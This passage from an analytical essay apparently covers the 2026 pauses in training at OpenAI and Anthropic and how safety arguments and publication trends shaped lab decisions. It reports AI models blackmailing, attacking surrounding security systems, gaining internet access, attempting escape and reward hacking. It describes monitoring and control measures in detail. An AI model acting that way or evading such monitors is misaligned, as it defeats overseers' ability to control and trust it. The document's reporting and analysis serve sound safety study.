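| An AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

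The researchers got the explanations in the third row by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples, then deleting those instructions before training on the examples. Deleting an instruction to behave well makes the good trait part of the model's ordinary use. Inoculation prompting does the reverse by leaving an instruction to misbehave in the training examples, which helps keep a bad trait out of ordinary use.

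In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These examples resemble the tests least, yet they worked as well as a set of closely matching text 28 times as large. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour stayed at 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

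Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved scores on those tests but not on separate, broader audits. Anthropic had used such examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This kind of training can stop tests from detecting a problem while leaving most of the problem in place. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk.

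Models trained on the advice examples did better on the broader audits, so some training carries over to unfamiliar situations. But Anthropic found these examples by trying many datasets and had no theory that could have identified them beforehand.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had a written rule that covered part of what happened in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous abilities, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra, then unreleased, had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI found that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

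On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run was on hold. Its stated reasons were the break-in, the finding about Astra and the speed of its own research. But it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

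The Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown began. The wording of the announcement suggests that the two weeks were already over on 18 August. If so, the pause started by 4 August, before the finding about Astra, which would make the break-in the more likely trigger.

During the pause OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered most dangerous. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who should stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their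 output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing the monitoring uses overall.

OpenAI also improved its reward models to catch unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task. It applied its training for honesty and against reward hacking at more stages of reinforcement learning.

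According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted only ten days later, on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. As evidence, it described a simulated test, based on the break-in, that gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had focused on this kind of restraint when training Astra. Given the experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Astra might do less well in situations that are less like the test.

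The new controls soon failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The run that had restarted in August was presumably among those stopped. During this second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. It expressed the hope that these documents would eventually become full safety cases like those in aviation, but acknowledged that such cases are harder to make for AI models.

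On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models with tighter security, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

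### Anthropic's smaller pause

Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as the company followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called the contrast a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

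On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused part of its RL. For several weeks, it had not trained unreleased models in its riskier environments while it built a program to detect and block escape attempts. It adapted the program so that training would not teach models to evade it. Most of this RL had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Given those dates, the pause was very likely under way when Anthropic said that it didn't need one. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant halting a model's training entirely, but readers of the risk report would not have guessed that some training had already stopped.

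The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause in some circumstances, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals race ahead. Six months later, Anthropic paused some training anyway, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

Anthropic first described the incidents as mostly operational failures, because an outside partner had left the internet connected and the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. After investigating further, it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In a simulated repeat of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated behavior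 this severe. The company responded in part by adding more alignment environments to RL, which reduced the biased reasoning.

### Calls for a slower pace

After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

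Pachocki went further in his essay of 6 September, where he said he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until there were shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to prioritise international coordination. He argued that rewarding good behaviour during RL works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He thought the best argument for continuing quickly was that people will need strong AI to defend themselves against other AI, but he warned against using it to excuse recklessness.

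Outside observers mostly welcomed the pauses but doubted they were enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventive controls were still missing. OpenAI's second pause, less than three weeks later, supports his point about controls. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive because she thought a pause should last as long as a laboratory needs to meet a reasonable safety standard.

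The companies also had selfish reasons to slow down. Nolan describes two rivals, both reportedly preparing to go public, that seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI's effort was legitimate but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If so, employees who believed the safety argument gave OpenAI a business reason to act on it.

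### Theory, incidents and the four tests

None of this changed the basic training method. Both companies resumed large-scale RL, and OpenAI restarted the largest run it had planned. The lasting changes were to details, such as which environments and examples a model trains on and what the rewards penalize. The pauses slowed only part of the work, for weeks at a time.

The general warning about reward hacking had existed for a decade without leading OpenAI to stop training. The first pause came within weeks of a break-in. Anthropic is a partial exception. It rolled back Mythos Preview and froze its environments months before the public incidents, but it was responding to cheating it had seen in its own models, beginning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

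The companies gave their safety reasons at the time and in unusual detail, though all of them had damaged reputations to repair. OpenAI mostly cited events and the abilities it measured in its models, but the rule it applied to Astra came from a framework first published in 2023, when the dangers the framework covered were largely theoretical. Anthropic's reasons are closer to the old theory. It blames flawed rewards for a disproportionate share of misbehaviour, and it ran an experiment to test this.

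OpenAI delayed its largest run, accepted the monitoring overhead and, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and took some researchers off pretraining and RL. However, any company whose software had broken into someone else's would have spent money on containment, even without knowing the arguments about reward maximizers. The money and time spent on alignment examples, repaired rewards and evidence of good behaviour before a run are better signs that the safety argument mattered.

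OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra under its framework even if the incidents had not happened, but kept RL running on its other models. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably still have closed the holes in their networks without the theory, but they would have had less reason to look for the cause of the incidents in their training rewards. Incidents alone do not seem to have been enough to make a laboratory pause. Axios reported that every major AI laboratory had disclosed cyber incidents that summer, yet by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that they had paused any training. The difference may be due to the severity of their incidents, the number of people at both companies who already believed that AI development should slow down, or both.

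## What publication counts show about the order of events

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic changed parts of their training after their own models had misbehaved, so the order of events in that case is clear. It is less clear for the two large shifts, from reinforcement learning (RL) to language models and later back to RL, but counts of published papers offer a rough check. If safety arguments caused these shifts, safety papers about each method should have become common before the laboratories changed course. The papers should have come afterward if researchers were instead turning to the systems that companies were already building.

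### What paper counts can miss

The test compares when laboratories adopted a method with when safety papers about it became common. If the papers came first, they may have influenced the laboratories, though the order alone doesn't prove it. If they came later, that may only be because researchers can't experiment on a system that nobody has built.

Publication counts miss arguments made in private. OpenAI announced its rule against grading written reasoning six months before it published an experiment on the subject. Someone who counted papers would conclude that the laboratory acted before the safety research, although a safety argument had shaped the decision. A count would also miss Geoffrey Irving's memo to DeepMind. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) note in *AI safety* that much interesting safety work appears only on blogs. They add that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which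 Karnofsky criticized in 2012 under its earlier name, had decided to keep most of its work unpublished for security reasons.

A research project also takes months, and a conference takes several more to review and publish the result, so a lag of less than about a year is weak evidence about the order of events.

### General research followed the laboratories to language models

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Papers on all varieties of RL rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. That looks like a boom, but the conferences grew almost as fast, from 2,445 papers to 19,800. RL's share was

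$$\frac{138}{2{,}445} \approx 5.6\% \text{ in 2017} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}202}{19{,}800} \approx 6.1\% \text{ in 2025.}$$

The share may have changed in between, but the number of RL papers grew every year. Researchers as a whole did not abandon RL when the leading laboratories turned to text.

The number of papers on language models rose much more abruptly. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", and in 2022 they were less than 4 percent of the total. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19 percent.

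Khanbayov and Kurban date when language models overtook reinforcement learning by comparing single labels instead of whole families of topics. "Large language models" passed "reinforcement learning" during 2024 and reached about 1,296 papers in 2025, compared with 595 for "reinforcement learning". Their popularity ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics, so a combined count might make the date somewhat earlier.

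Keywords from ICLR, one of the five conferences, show a similar pattern. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) lists the 20 keywords that authors chose most often each year. The 2018 list included both "reinforcement learning" and "deep reinforcement learning", but nothing about language models. "Deep reinforcement learning" dropped out in 2022, and "language model" and "large language model" entered in 2023. Authors had submitted the 2023 papers in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain why language models first reached the list. GPT-3 can explain it, because it was already more than two years old when the papers were submitted.

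Experts on research trends did not predict this. In March 2019, Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) analysed the most-cited recent papers on the preprint server arXiv. Those in machine learning centred on RL and on adversarial methods, in which one network is trained to fool another or someone tries to fool a network. Eger and his colleagues predicted that both would keep their lead in the short and medium term, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February and was already scaling up text prediction.

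### Safety papers before the first shift

Juric and colleagues searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas of AI safety, ethics and policy. They found that activity rose markedly from 2015, with interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, contributing the most growth. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system), the topics closest to the classic warnings about reward maximizers, were among those with few papers. When OpenAI built GPT-1 in 2018, there was no large published literature on these topics to push it away from reinforcement learning. But a few papers can still influence a small company, and OpenAI employed some of the people who had written them.

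A rise in papers on reward learning before 2018 would not show a rise in concern about safety. In reward learning, a machine infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, as in RLHF. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by their citations of one another and found three clusters on reward learning, with 4,039 papers in all. The most-cited works dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009, well before most of the safety debate. Toner and Acharya thought much of the research was done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

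They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers about the future and risks of AI, in which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were among the four most-cited works. From a sample, they estimated that 41 percent of the papers, or roughly 520, were relevant to AI safety. This is probably the nearest thing to a count of the literature behind the old warnings. That literature grew steadily from 2010.

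### Safety papers on agents and on language models

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) found that alignment research was growing quickly by mid-2022, with several subfields emerging in parallel. This overall growth does not show whether researchers were moving from RL agents to language models.

The topics of published safety papers give some indication of the order of events. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers found by November 2023. The terms in their titles and abstracts fell into four clusters: people and society, safe RL, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. Language models had no cluster of their own a year after ChatGPT's release, partly because the search terms included "reinforcement learning" but no phrase for language models. The review also left out forum posts and most preprints,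 where much of the newest work appears.

Most safe RL papers in this review are about keeping a robot or controller within set limits while it learns, which is a narrower problem than the danger Bostrom described. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk, and the smallest group covered agents that bypass their reward signals or resist correction. Safe RL could therefore be a large field while the classic argument about reward maximizers remained a small part of it.

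*LLLMs* (2025) surveys papers on the limitations of language models, from hallucination and bias to security. It reports that before the second quarter of 2023, most of these topics appeared in fewer than 25 papers from ACL, the main conference on language processing, and fewer than 100 on arXiv. The numbers then rose sharply, soon after the release of ChatGPT and nearly three years after that of GPT-3. Many of these papers are about reliability more than safety, but the counts suggest that most researchers began to study the dangers and defects of language models after companies had made them widely available.

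### Total output

Safety research as a whole grew 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, according to *The state of global AI research* by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives the totals as around 1,800 papers in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022. The Observatory estimates that safety makes up about 2 percent of AI research. Toner and Acharya, using eight technical clusters and a different definition, put the share below 1 percent, so estimates of the field's size can differ by a factor of two.

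These totals don't separate safety papers about RL from safety papers about language models. They also reflect universities much more than the companies that made the training decisions. In the newer data on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, which cover 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University, with 588. A safety team that persuaded its own executives might add few or no articles to such a count.

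### The lags

The table gives the best dates these sources allow, but "dominant" is a strong word for any of these topics. RL was the most common topic label at the five conferences before 2024, yet it made up only about 6 percent of papers in 2017, even counting all its varieties.

| Training method | Laboratories adopt it | Dominant in general research | Dominant in safety research | Lag behind the laboratories |
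|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL from scratch | From 2013 | By about 2018, until 2024 | No yearly count; one of four main clusters in papers up to 2023 | General: at most about 5 years. Safety: unknown |
| Language models | 2018 to 2020 | 2024 | No yearly count; papers on limitations rise sharply in 2023 | General: about 4 years after GPT-3. Safety: perhaps 3 years |
| RL applied to language models | From September 2024 | No separate count | No yearly count | Unknown |

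For language models, the order of events is consistent with laboratories moving first and both kinds of research following. The estimate for safety research is rough because it comes from a survey that covers much more than safety. Counting from GPT-1 in 2018 instead of GPT-3 in 2020 makes every lag in that row two years longer. No reasonable choice of dates puts a wave of safety papers on language models before OpenAI's decision to train them.

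The publication counts are evidence against the idea that a broad research movement led OpenAI to work on text. They are weaker evidence about the influence of Amodei's team, which wanted language models that people could give feedback on. Acting on that team's reasoning took only a few people with access to computing power, and its 2019 paper would count as one article.

### Did safety research return to RL before o1?

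Establishing the order of events would require yearly counts, in the same categories, from before and after o1-preview's release in September 2024. None of these datasets has them. The closest is a series of annual lists by Arb Research. The 2025 list, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, sorts papers and posts by research agenda, but it covers the year from 30 November 2024, which is entirely after the release.

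| Research agenda | Outputs listed, December 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, an interpretability method | 44 |
| Control of models that may be working against their developers | 22 |
| Monitoring of chains of thought | 17 |
| Safety of RL, including reward learning and reward hacking | 11 |
| Assistance games | 5 |
| Mild optimization, meaning systems that settle for "good enough" | 4 |
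| Scientist AI | 2 |

More of the listed work was about reading the reasoning of the new models than about RL itself. The agendas closest to the original worry about reward maximizers were small, but other agendas also deal with the effects of RL under different names, so the count of 11 outputs is a minimum.

Comparing this list with earlier ones would not show a trend. The 2025 review has about 800 links, against 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but the team searched harder and reorganized the categories, according to its *Methodology* page. The team estimates there that the field grows around 20 percent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase probably came from the wider search.

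Paper counts from general research give a hint about timing. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the keyword "reasoning" appeared on 47 papers in 2024 and 216 in 2025. All five conferences had closed their 2024 submissions before OpenAI released o1-preview that September, so some researchers were already working on reasoning, though not necessarily with RL. The jump came in the following year's papers. Khanbayov and Kurban also find that RL papers grew faster in 2024 and 2025, and suggest that work on RLHF and reasoning models was the cause. Their keywords do not show whether researchers wanted better models or were worried about them.

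"Return" may also be the wrong word for academic safety research, because safe RL was still one of its largest branches in late 2023, when the laboratories were putting most of their computing into pretraining. Cotra's 2022 essay described the danger of combining RL with language models two years before o1, but one essay doesn't show how many other people were working on it. Counting safety papers from 2022 to 2026 by submission date and the training method they study could settle the matter.
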